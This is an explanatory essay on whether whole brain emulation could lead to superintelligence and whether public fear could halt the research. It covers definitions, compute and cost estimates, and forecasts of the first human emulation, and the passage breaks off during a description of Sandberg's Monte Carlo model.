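# Superintelligence through brain emulation, and whether fear could stop the research

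## The proposal and the prediction that fear would stop it

Brain emulation is a proposed way of making a computer do what a brain does. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, use the scan to work out how its cells affect one another, and run a model of those cells on a computer. Nobody has yet done this for a human brain. The proposal interests people who think about the future of AI because a human mind in software need not stay at human level. Its operators could run it faster than any living brain, copy it many times, or alter it. One speculation is that the public would become frightened and the research would stop before it led to superintelligence.

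### The terms

A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. This definition follows the Oxford philosopher Bostrom (1998), whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills in that work. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not single intellects that someone could hold a conversation with. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher Chalmers (2010), defines a superintelligence as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. A perfect copy of an ordinary brain would not meet either definition. It would be human-level AI, roughly what people now call AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people). Reaching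 superintelligence through brain emulation therefore requires emulating a human brain and then improving the emulation.

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where it describes a program that reproduces the inner workings of another program or machine. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) contrasted it with simulation, which can match a brain's outputs without reproducing what causes them. A brain emulation matches the outputs by reproducing their causes, at a chosen level of detail.

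Sandberg and Bostrom also defined simulation and emulation formally. The brain's state at time t is x(t), its input is I and its output is O(t). The brain follows a rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and produces O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with state X(t) and rule F simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and a nearly matching start, it yields the same outputs to within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f under a one-to-one mapping between the states of the two systems. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that this is too strict for real brains, which probably contain chaotic dynamics, so a copy that started in a slightly different state would drift away from the original. But brains already tolerate a good deal of internal noise. Sandberg and Bostrom were therefore willing to accept a model whose errors are smaller than that noise, because it would behave as the original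 might have behaved.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a diary. Suppose someone trains a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on one person's diary. The model learns to imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If someone then asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent a plausible answer, because a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain and cannot determine that brain's internal state. A true emulation would contain the trace of the memory, or would show that there was none.

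A model can be an emulation without being a good one. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven properties, including how accurate the wiring is, what share of neurons is included and how well connections can change, and they treat accuracy of prediction as a separate measure. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 percent of the original's neurons. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain and the synapses that connect them. A frozen emulation is one whose synapses do not change, so it cannot learn or form lasting memories.

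Emulating a brain "at a chosen level of detail" rests on a major scientific assumption that finer details can be ignored. A programmer can reproduce an old computer by copying what it does with its bits and ignoring the currents in its circuits, because the currents do not disturb the logic. Brain emulation needs a similar cut-off somewhere between single atoms and the whole brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that it is infeasible if no such cut-off exists. They listed eleven candidate levels, from abstract information-processing modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop in Oxford, most experts favoured levels 4 to 6, which run from networks of spiking neurons to models that also track the chemistry inside each compartment of a cell.

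If it does have one, researchers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. They would need little more than a complete list of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment.

Brain-inspired AI requires more understanding of the brain than emulation does, but far less scanning, because its builders borrow principles from neuroscience, such as a learning rule, rather than copy a particular brain. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, calls this approach "neuromorphic AI" and distinguishes it from emulation. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, does the same in *Whole brain emulation*, a short profile of the field. It also warns that data gathered for emulation could teach researchers enough neuroscience to build brain-inspired AI.

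An emulation can be generic, modelling a typical human brain from pooled data, or person-specific, keeping an individual's memories and character. By Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria, a generic emulation must show the full range of normal human behaviour and learn as humans do. A person-specific one must resemble the original brain more than any other brain and retain most of its memories and skills. They listed being conscious and being the same person as further goals, but did not examine whether an emulation would achieve them. The brain route could use either kind, though a copy of a trained scientist would already have the education that a generic emulation would need before it could do research.

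### How the proposal developed

The roboticist Hans Moravec described one of the best-known early versions of the idea in *Mind Children* (1988), in which a robot surgeon copies a patient's brain into a computer layer by layer. He proposed the operation as a way for people to keep up with intelligent machines and did not expect it to produce the first ones.

Bostrom's 1998 paper also drew on the brain, but it was mostly about brain-inspired AI. He proposed to find the brain's initial structure and its learning rules, which he thought might number only two or three, then connect an artificial network to cameras and microphones and let it learn as a child does. He discussed copying the brain neuron by neuron mainly to set an upper limit on the computing power needed. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and arrived at roughly 10^17 operations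 per second. Moravec's figure was about 10^14, a thousand times lower, because he had compared the human retina with programs that also find edges in images, and scaled up from there. The difference is a rough measure of how much computing power an engineer might save by understanding a piece of brain well enough to rewrite it, instead of copying it cell by cell.

Bostrom added emulation of a particular person to the paper only in a 2005 postscript, where he called it an extreme version of his method. An "upload" on a fast computer would think as the original person did, but faster, and he called such an upload weakly superintelligent. Later changes to its architecture might also make it think better.

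Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap turned brain emulation into an engineering programme with three parts: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model. Its main advantage was a well-defined goal. They argued that a planner could at least list what emulation requires, whereas nobody could say how far AI was from success. They also thought that human-level AI might come first, which would remove some of the scientific and economic reasons to emulate brains but might also speed up the neuroscience.

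Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) presented emulation and machine AI as the two main pathways to superintelligence, according to *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review in the magazine *Reason*. He thought it plausible that machine AI would reach it first. The economist Robin Hanson, who had taken part in the Oxford workshop, assumed the opposite in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy of emulated workers who arrive before other AI reaches human level. 80,000 Hours hedges, saying that emulation seems likely this century unless another form of AI arrives first and changes the course of events.

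### The prediction about fear

Chalmers gave the clearest account of how such research might stop. His argument for superintelligence has three stages: human-level AI, AI beyond any human, and AI far beyond any human. He supports the first stage partly with emulation: the brain is a machine, we will have the capacity to emulate it, and if we emulate it there will be AI. He qualifies each stage with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers mentions disasters, disinclination (people could create such systems but do not want to) and active prevention. He imagines that we, or our successors, might decide that an intelligence explosion would be bad and block the research leading to it.

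Fear could work through both disinclination and law. It may lead neuroscientists to choose another field and foundations to withhold funding from the research, and it can lead a legislature to pass a law against it.

Chalmers's qualification about defeaters also applies to the emulation argument, so he allowed that brain emulation could be halted, though he did not predict that it would be. He thought that nothing within the study of AI can rule out a defeater, and that estimating how likely one is requires arguments from other grounds.

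Two earlier writers had considered whether public fear would stop the research and expected that it would not. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that progress toward superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He reasoned that each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Bostrom, writing in 1998, thought fear might have slightly more effect. Up to human level, he expected profit and military demand to easily overpower any resistance, since every step is profitable and none is a natural place to stop. Beyond human level, he could imagine strong political forces against further work, because people might see a threat to the supremacy or survival of the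 species. Even then, he thought development might well continue, since the forces in favour could prevent a collective decision to ban the research from being reached or carried out.

Both arguments rest on incentives. Neither writer checked them against the record of actual prohibitions, and the only laws Vinge mentions at this point are fictional. Both men were also thinking of AI in general, which the computer industry supports. Brain emulation has less support. Sandberg and Bostrom found that some of the techniques it needs, such as handling very large numbers of tissue samples, had few researchers and little commercial demand, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly toward emulation. Fear might stop work in so small a field much more easily than in the chip industry.

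In these passages, Chalmers, Vinge and Bostrom do not defend the narrower prediction that fear will halt brain emulation, so anyone assessing it has to put together the case for it first.

### The argument in six premises

1. Researchers can emulate a human brain.
2. They can then make the emulation superintelligent.
3. Left alone, they would do this before any other route to superintelligence succeeds.
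4. The approach of such an emulation frightens many people.
5. The fear produces restrictions.
6. The restrictions reach this research, and they hold.

Premises 1 to 3 determine whether a halt would matter, and premises 4 to 6 determine whether one would happen. A halt could happen without mattering. A frightened public could ban research that was never going to work, or could stop emulation completely and find that another kind of AI had made the ban irrelevant. The six premises are also less likely to hold together than they seem when considered one at a time. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, should give all six together about 26 percent.

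Premise 1 faces philosophical objections as well as technical difficulties. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine can emulate human thought. Chalmers replied that both still allow the brain to be a mechanism of some kind, so an artificial system could in principle use the same processes. That reply defends the possibility of human-level AI, but it gives less support to emulation on an ordinary computer, which requires whatever matters in the brain to be computable. John Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulated brain might have no mind. This hardly matters for the present argument, because a system that behaves superintelligently would change the world whether or not it understands anything. Chalmers took most seriously the objection that something nonphysical steers the brain. He saw little evidence for it but did not call the matter settled.

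Premise 2 needs separate support because, as Chalmers also noticed, emulating a brain more accurately does not make it any cleverer.

Premises 4 and 5 depend on people seeing the technology coming, which depends in turn on which part of it matures last. Sandberg and Bostrom reasoned that if computing power is the last obstacle, emulations of ever more complex animals will appear as computers improve, and society will have time to react. If the last obstacle is scan resolution, or the science of turning scans into working models, computers will already be powerful enough when researchers overcome it. A small project could then move quickly from simple animals to humans, with little public debate beforehand. They added that where money is the main constraint, governments and investors have more control over the pace. 80,000 Hours is more confident that there will be a warning, because it thinks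 researchers will very likely emulate simple organisms such as the roundworm *C. elegans* well before they can emulate people.

The word "reach" in premise 6 matters because much of the technology needed for brain emulation is also developed for other uses. Computers are improved for the mass market, and microscopes and image-processing software are improved for the rest of biology. A law against human brain emulation would not stop this development unless it specifically covered it.

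### Kinds of restriction

People use "ban" loosely for several kinds of restriction. A moratorium is a halt meant to be temporary, either voluntary or legally binding, which its sponsors usually intend to lift once some condition is met. A ban is a legal prohibition with no planned end. In a funding pause, a funder refuses to pay for certain work, but the work remains legal for anyone who has other funding. All three can cause displacement, in which the restricted research moves to another country, funder or method.

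Suppose a government agency stops paying for high-resolution scans of human brain tissue. If a private donor pays instead and the same laboratories carry on, the research has moved. If the laboratories lose half their staff and reach the same result ten years late, the agency has slowed it. The research has halted only if nobody anywhere does it for as long as the restriction lasts. A legislator who looks only at laboratories at home can't tell whether the work has ended or moved abroad. In these terms, Vinge claims that the research will always be fully displaced, so a law affects who achieves the result but cannot prevent it.

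Displacement to another method matters particularly for brain emulation, because neuroscientists shut out by a ban could take their data and skills into brain-inspired AI, which would bring a different superintelligence closer. And because premise 3 describes a race, a delay can sometimes have the same effect as a halt. For example, a ten-year delay takes emulation out of contention if some other form of AI arrives in the ninth year.

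## How a copied brain could become superintelligent

A faithful copy of a brain is only as clever as the person it came from. The second premise is that researchers could make such a copy far more intelligent. They could run it faster, run many copies of it, or edit it. Each method corresponds to a form of superintelligence in Bostrom's 2014 book. A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any mind or organisation that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

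Running an emulation faster and copying it mainly require more computing power. Editing it also requires knowing what to change.

### Running faster and copying

An emulation calculates the brain's state in small time steps. If each step covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity and the computer finishes it in a hundredth of a millisecond, the emulated person lives through ten seconds for every second of real time. Bostrom imagined that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

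Given enough time, the original person could have had any idea that such an emulation would have. Vinge doubted that speed alone would achieve much, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. The comparison is a little unfair to people, who do make discoveries when they have enough time. But a fast emulation also has to wait for the outside world. To an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed, a month spent growing a cell culture for an experiment would feel like more than 800 years.

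Training a scientist takes about 25 years, but an emulated scientist can be duplicated in the time it takes to copy a file, and the copy starts with everything the first one knows. The copies then diverge as they have different experiences. They also share the original's blind spots, so a thousand copies of one chemist are probably less useful than a thousand different chemists. A team of copies resembles a company, which Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excluded, but his 2014 category of collective superintelligence could include it.

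In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes an economy of copied brains. Employers copy the most productive workers, so most emulated workers are copies of fewer than a thousand people. Anyone can add a worker who would earn more than the hardware costs, so competition pushes wages down to roughly the cost of running an emulation. A busy worker can make a copy of itself that does a few hours' work and then ends or retires. The typical worker runs about a thousand times faster than a human, and the economy doubles every month or so. Hanson assumes that people can make only small useful changes to emulated minds, so this growth comes from the speed and number of workers, who are individually no cleverer than very able humans. Only the economy as a whole might count as superintelligent.

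Hanson's account depends on an emulation costing less to run than a human costs to employ.

### Levels of detail and their computing demand

The computing power needed to run an emulation depends mostly on how much biological detail the model includes. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the main choices. In one of the simplest models, leaky integrate-and-fire, a neuron is a single point whose only changing quantity is its voltage. Incoming signals raise the voltage, which leaks back towards its resting level. If it crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. This takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations for each millisecond of simulated time. The Hodgkin–Huxley model also calculates how channels in the cell's membrane open and close, and takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations for the same millisecond.

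Multi-compartment models divide the neuron into connected segments, each with its own voltage and channels, because the branches of a real neuron can process signals before they reach the cell body. Two to five segments may be enough for many purposes, though some models have thousands. Molecular dynamics is the most detailed approach and simulates individual atoms. Even powerful computers can simulate only a few microseconds this way, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to emulate even a single neuron for a useful period.

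Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a whole human brain for most of their eleven levels of detail. They multiplied the number of items in the model by the operations each item needs per time step and the number of time steps per second. Each level from 4 to 10 adds detail to the one above it.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
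|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Firing of individual neurons, changing synapses | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each compartment | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^6 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene expression | 10^7 | 10^26 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 |
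| 9 | Location of those complexes inside the cell | 10^9 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 |

Sandberg and Bostrom described these as order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". Their entries for level 4 multiply to 10^19, ten times the figure they printed. The larger uncertainty is which level is necessary. Even within the range that most experts at their workshop favoured, level 6 needs ten million times as much computing power as level 4.

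In *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), an interview with the AI safety institute MIRI, the neuroscientist Randal Koene said that the workshop's report dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data. He said it did not explicitly address system identification, which means working out the rules of a "black box" whose workings are unknown. Without system identification, researchers cannot tell which details they can safely leave out.

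Zanichelli and colleagues calculated the computing power needed for two reference cases, both of which leave out long-term learning. The more detailed case appears in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo djbinder posted on LessWrong in 2026. In that case, each neuron has five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments, each synapse briefly strengthens or weakens with use, and a human brain needs 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Zanichelli's co-author Schons, estimates that a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and a mouse brain about 20. Even then, the chips would spend most of their time moving data.

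All these figures are for reproducing the brain's mechanisms. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing would be enough to do the brain's work by any method. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making the estimate. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough, given suitable software. That is 14,000 times less than the detailed reference case. An engineer who knew how to write that software would need far less computing than an emulation and would not need to copy a brain.

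### The running cost of one emulation

The memo estimates the cost of the detailed case. Its author worked on it with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations, so the results need checking. A reader can check the main steps by hand.

A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. The model updates each one 10,000 times per second of brain time, using 8 operations per update, which makes roughly 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second. The 86 billion neurons add only about 2 percent. The H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, can perform about 67 trillion of the necessary operations per second (67 TFLOP/s), so the arithmetic alone would need about 200,000 chips. Fetching every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second would slow the chips down, and the author thinks 400,000 to a million chips is more realistic for a program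 written this way.

Most of that work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire 1 to 5 times a second, so more than 99.9 percent of the updates process no new signal. An event-driven simulation ignores a synapse until a signal arrives, then works out in one calculation how far its state has decayed since the last signal. This takes about 100 operations per signal, compared with 80,000 operations per synapse every second in the original program. The arithmetic for synapses falls several hundredfold, but the total falls less because the neurons still need an update at every step and GPUs handle scattered signals inefficiently. The author expects an overall saving of 10 to 50 times. Lower numerical precision roughly offsets the extra arithmetic of long-term learning, which the memo adds to the model.

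Sandberg and Bostrom had concluded that event-driven simulation is about as fast as step-by-step simulation. Their estimate differs from the memo's because the two assume different step-by-step programs. Sandberg and Bostrom's step-by-step program updates each neuron 10,000 times a second. Their event-driven program updates a neuron whenever a signal reaches one of its 10,000 synapses, which is also 10,000 updates a second if neurons fire once a second. The memo's step-by-step program does far more work because it updates every synapse at every step. Much of the memo's saving therefore comes from using an inefficient program as the baseline, and 200,000 chips was probably never a realistic requirement.

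Once the computer has fewer calculations to do, memory becomes the limit. It has to store the state of every synapse, whether or not a signal is passing through it. The memo's estimate for this is 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing that much would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips, but the memo's range is 10,000 to 40,000, with a central estimate of 20,000.

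The difference arises because the appendix's central case assumes that researchers can delete enough weak synapses to cut the required memory to about 2 petabytes, and its lowest case assumes about 1 petabyte. According to the appendix, nobody has validated this pruning in detailed brain simulations. The main text presents pruning as a further saving, although the central estimate already relies on it. Schons also estimates 20,000 chips, but for far simpler neurons, so the memo's figure doesn't confirm his.

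Renting an H100 costs about 2 dollars an hour, so running the emulation on 20,000 of them would cost about 40,000 dollars an hour. Without pruning, it would cost 75,000 to 125,000 dollars an hour.

The time step also limits the emulation's speed. Each step simulates 100 microseconds of brain activity, so the computer must finish it within 100 microseconds to keep pace with a living brain, and within 100/N microseconds to run N times faster. In that time, each chip has to update its neurons and exchange signals with the other chips. If 20,000 chips share the brain, each holds about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times real time, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for communication. At ten times real time, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short to update the neurons.

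The limit of about five times real time applies to this number of chips. Twice as many would halve the updating time and might make ten times real time possible, at twice the price. But at 100 times real time a step lasts 1 microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return, so adding chips no longer helps. Bostrom's thesis writer, running at 10,000 times real time, would need a step every 10 nanoseconds, and light travels only 3 metres in that time. The hardware would have to be very compact, or distant parts of the model would have to communicate less often than every step. Less frequent communication might work, because signals in a real brain can take several milliseconds to travel between distant regions. Nobody has come close to testing any of this at full scale. A 2024 simulation of 86 billion much simpler neurons ran about 120 times slower than a brain.

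Hanson's economy could not start at these prices. The memo compares the emulation with a senior professional who costs 200 dollars an hour. At one to five times human speed, an hour of the emulation's work costs 8,000 to 40,000 dollars, or 40 to 200 times as much. The supply of computing power also limits copying. The memo uses an estimate from the forecast *AI 2027* that the world will have computing power equal to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. All of it would run about 2,000 emulations, or between 640 and 1,070 without pruning. At five times human speed, 2,000 emulations would do about as much work as an impressive research institute of 10,000 people, though larger institutes already exist.

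### Ways to reduce the cost

Computers get cheaper, and a human emulation is unlikely to exist for many years, so today's prices may be a poor guide to its eventual cost. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom found that the amount of memory a dollar could buy was growing tenfold every 4.8 years. At that pace, a price 40 to 200 times a professional's wage would fall to that wage in about 8 to 11 years, or a year or two later without pruning. The old trend may not apply to the expensive, fast memory in AI chips. Still, 40,000 dollars an hour is a weak objection to the brain route if emulation is decades away. Cheaper chips would help less with speed, which also depends on how quickly the chips can communicate.

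Pruning the weakest synapses is more doubtful. A few synapses are very strong and many are weak, so deleting the weakest 50 to 90 percent might change little while cutting memory by a factor of 2 to 10. But an emulation that has to learn may need some of its weak synapses, since learning could strengthen them later. A pruned emulation that behaves normally for a minute might still be worse at learning a new skill. Researchers would have to compare pruned and unpruned emulations over long periods to find out.

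Distillation could save much more. AI developers already use it to train a small neural network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Here the emulation would be the large network. The memo's author thinks the computing required would depend on what the small network can learn from. If the brain divides neatly into regions, developers could train a replacement for each region on the signals that pass in and out of it, which would give them a lot of data quickly. If they can use only the emulated person's behaviour, they would get far less information per hour and have to run the emulation much longer.

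The author guesses that distillation could capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour at a tolerable cost, but is much less confident that it could capture how their beliefs and memories develop over months or years. A small network might have to learn that from an emulation that has lived through those years. At 40,000 dollars an hour and five times real time, one year of an emulated person's life takes about ten weeks and costs 70 million dollars. A large AI company could pay for several such years, so price alone would not prevent an attempt. Checking that the small network has learned the right thing would be harder, because a network trained only on behaviour can invent what it has not learned, like the language model trained on a diary.

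If distillation could reduce an emulation to Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second, about 15 H100s could run it for 30 dollars an hour, and the world's chips at the end of 2026 could run more than two million such workers. Hanson's economy would then be conceivable. But 15 H100s together have only 1.2 terabytes of fast memory, less than a thousandth of what the memo's pruned emulation needs. No one knows whether distillation can preserve a person's skills through that much compression.

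### Editing the brain

Cheaper emulations would still have human minds, so quality superintelligence requires changing how an emulation thinks. Some writers expect this to be possible. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that an emulation could modify itself to become more intelligent.

Experiments on a brain would be easier in software. Researchers could save an emulation, alter a copy, test it and discard the change if it failed. They could adjust one type of synapse throughout the brain, which no drug can do cleanly, or add neurons without being limited by the size of the skull. People with the same basic brain design differ widely in ability, which suggests that some changes would help. Researchers who found out why people differ might be able to raise an average emulation to the level of a gifted person.

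That would still leave it at human level. To go further, researchers would need changes that evolution has not already tried in people, and there is probably room for them. Even according to the sceptical memo, evolution worked under severe physical constraints and chemistry limits how brains can learn. A computer removes some of those limits. The human brain is also about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, which many people take as a sign that more neurons can produce a different quality of thought.

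But a child's brain learns to use its neurons as it grows, and an adult emulation with a large new region would have to learn to use that region too. Researchers could instead raise an enlarged generic emulation from infancy, but they might not discover that the design was bad until the end. Twenty years of development would take four years at five times real time. At $40,000 an hour, that would cost about $1.4 billion, before counting the extra neurons.

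The memo's author doubts that an emulated person is a better starting point than purpose-built AI for a superintelligence that shares human values. One reason is that even small chemical changes have noticeable effects on people. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation. Some antidepressants alter emotional processing. A difference of one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects cognitive style. The author reasons that making someone substantially smarter would be a much larger intervention, with effects that would be very hard to interpret.

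The argument is persuasive about blind changes but less so about careful ones. Drugs reach the whole brain and often the rest of the body, so their side effects don't prove that a precise edit would have the same problem. The memo also contains evidence that brains can survive major changes, because patients who lose large amounts of tissue through injury or surgery can still think and speak. The author explains this by arguing that the brain's moment-to-moment signalling is robust, while the rules by which synapses change over hours and days are delicate. If so, an edited emulation could pass a conversation test on the first day, then become confused or turn into a different person over the following months. Researchers would have to run each version for a long time before trusting it. Simulating one month at five times real time costs nearly 6 million dollars at the memo's central price,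 and a serious search might need thousands of trials.

Researchers could test fewer edits if they understood what they were changing. The weakness of brain emulation is that they might copy a brain without understanding its intelligence, but would probably need that understanding to raise its intelligence by editing. Emulated neuroscientists might provide it, if they were cheap enough to run in large numbers and fast enough to do decades of analysis in a few years. Quality superintelligence would then come after speed and copying, and would depend on the same cost reductions.

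## Forecasts of the first human brain emulation

Recent forecasts of the first human brain emulation range from the late 2040s to 2125. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast neuroscience can advance, and partly because they are predicting different milestones: an emulation of a specific person, a generic emulation, or the availability of all the necessary tools.

### The survey of neuroscientists

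Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024, mostly about how brains store long-term memories. One group had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. Of the 273 engram researchers who received invitations, 33 replied (12.1 percent). The other group came from the programmes of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 of 3,830 replied (7.3 percent). The questions about emulation came near the end, and only 230 people finished the questionnaire, so the forecast dates probably come from little more than 230 answers.

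The questionnaire defined a whole brain emulation as "an artificial digital version of a brain" that copies the original's internal causes. The copy must be so close that its responses "would be indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based". Respondents then said by which year "there will have existed a whole brain emulation" of one or more *C. elegans* worms, mice and humans. For each species they gave three years, by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident. The median answers were:

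| Species | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Each row shows how unsure a typical respondent was. It does not show how far respondents disagreed with one another.

The dates for human emulation are also imprecise, because respondents had to round their estimates to one of twelve options: every tenth year from 2025 to 2095, then 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". The median of 2125 therefore stands for something like 2110 to 2137. About a tenth of respondents gave human emulation less than a 10 percent chance of ever happening.

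Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked whether a dead brain holds enough information to decode memories. Respondents were to suppose that an animal's brain had been preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue chemically and then stores it at very low temperature, and that the procedure had worked perfectly. They estimated the probability that the brain "would retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median was 41 percent, but the answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent.

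For a more demanding question, respondents assumed that researchers had a detailed structural map of one animal's brain, plus recordings of brain activity from other members of its species. They then estimated the chance that "a whole brain emulation could in theory be created" that reproduced the mapped animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median answer was 40 percent, rising to 62 percent if the recordings came from the same animal.

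The median respondent was 90 percent confident of a human emulation by 2200, yet the median chance that a brain's structure and recordings from that same brain would suffice to emulate it, even in theory, was only 62 percent. These figures seem inconsistent, but some respondents may expect emulation to use other kinds of data too, and the two medians need not describe the same people. Many respondents may also never have thought hard about the dates. In their comments, some called even their answers about memory storage, a subject much closer to their work, "wild speculation".

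With response rates this low, the people who replied may differ from those who did not. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to answer. Two of the survey's authors have also written about brain preservation as a bridge to future medicine. If that interest influenced the survey, it would probably have produced early dates, but the survey's central estimate of 2125 is the latest of any forecast discussed here.

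### Schons's earlier dates

Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about one billion dollars, and the first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these budgets and timelines optimistic. He says either project could easily cost ten times as much, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. His forecast for the first human emulation therefore runs from the late 2040s to the late 2090s.

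The forecast applies only if someone first emulates a brain of fewer than a million neurons, such as a larval zebrafish's or a fruit fly's. Schons thinks this could take three to eight years and about 100 million dollars, which would mean success between about 2029 and 2034. No one has done this yet. In September 2026, after videos of virtual flies playing computer games appeared online, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement.

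In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research nonprofit in Seattle, gave the same estimate of three to eight years for emulating small animals and put human emulation "a few decades away". Its article describes the report that Schons led, and an Allen Institute investigator co-wrote that report, so the two forecasts are hardly independent.

The hardest part of the timetable to believe is the recording of brain activity. Modellers need recordings to set the properties of each neuron, and Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method has yet captured every spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any organism. By Schons's figures, electrodes in the 1980s could sample about 5 cells 200 times a second. Optical microscopes can now sample a million cells 20 times a second. That is a rise from 1,000 to 20 million measurements a second in about 40 years. Sampling every neuron in a human brain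 200 times a second would take 17.2 trillion measurements, or 860,000 times as many as today. If the old rate of growth continued, researchers would get there in about 55 years, around 2080. (Schons puts the past increase at only 1,000-fold, which would make the wait longer.)

Schons's late-2040s date depends on a shortcut. He suggests that researchers could infer what neurons do from their structure and molecules, which can be examined in dead tissue. He describes this approach as speculative and surprisingly underexplored. Equipment prices would also have to fall. At today's prices, he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about a hundred billion dollars, more than his central budget estimate for the entire emulation.

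### A company's target and a public forecast

The startup Eon Systems has a much nearer target. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years. In March 2026 the company publicised its virtual fly, a computer model of a fruit fly's brain connected to a simulated body, so the target date is around early 2028.

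Nobody else expects to have mapped even the wiring of a mouse brain by then. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of one by 2028. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* reports an estimate that the full mouse map will take another 10 to 15 years, while Schons, who is more hopeful about new methods, thinks it could take about five. Eon could run 70 million model neurons in 2028 if it guessed much of their wiring, but the result would not be a copy of a mouse's brain. Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* called the timeline ambitious, "to put it mildly". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the company's fly as "still very much a work-in-progress". The mouse target therefore shows how ambitious Eon is more than it shows when a mouse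 emulation will exist.

The forecasting platform Metaculus collects predictions from volunteers. In October 2025, its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) showed an estimate of November 2073 from 173 forecasters. A related Metaculus question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), displayed the same estimate with a range of January 2042 to 2207. Forecasters may wait decades to learn whether they were right, so they have little reason to revise old answers. On a third question, 41 forecasters expected an hour of the first emulation's subjective time to cost about $7,600 (with a range of $138 to $381,000), which few employers would pay for an ordinary worker.

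### Sandberg's model

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, tried to calculate a date from its parts. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times to find out how often each result occurs. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, ran 100,000 scenarios, each of which went through four steps:

1. **Hardware.** The program draws a level of biological detail, usually close to the electrical behaviour of individual cells, and looks up the computing power C that it requires. It draws a computing budget B between one million and one billion dollars. It also draws a curve M(t) for the computing power that a dollar will buy in year t, fitted to historical data. Hardware is ready in the first year when M(t) × B reaches C.
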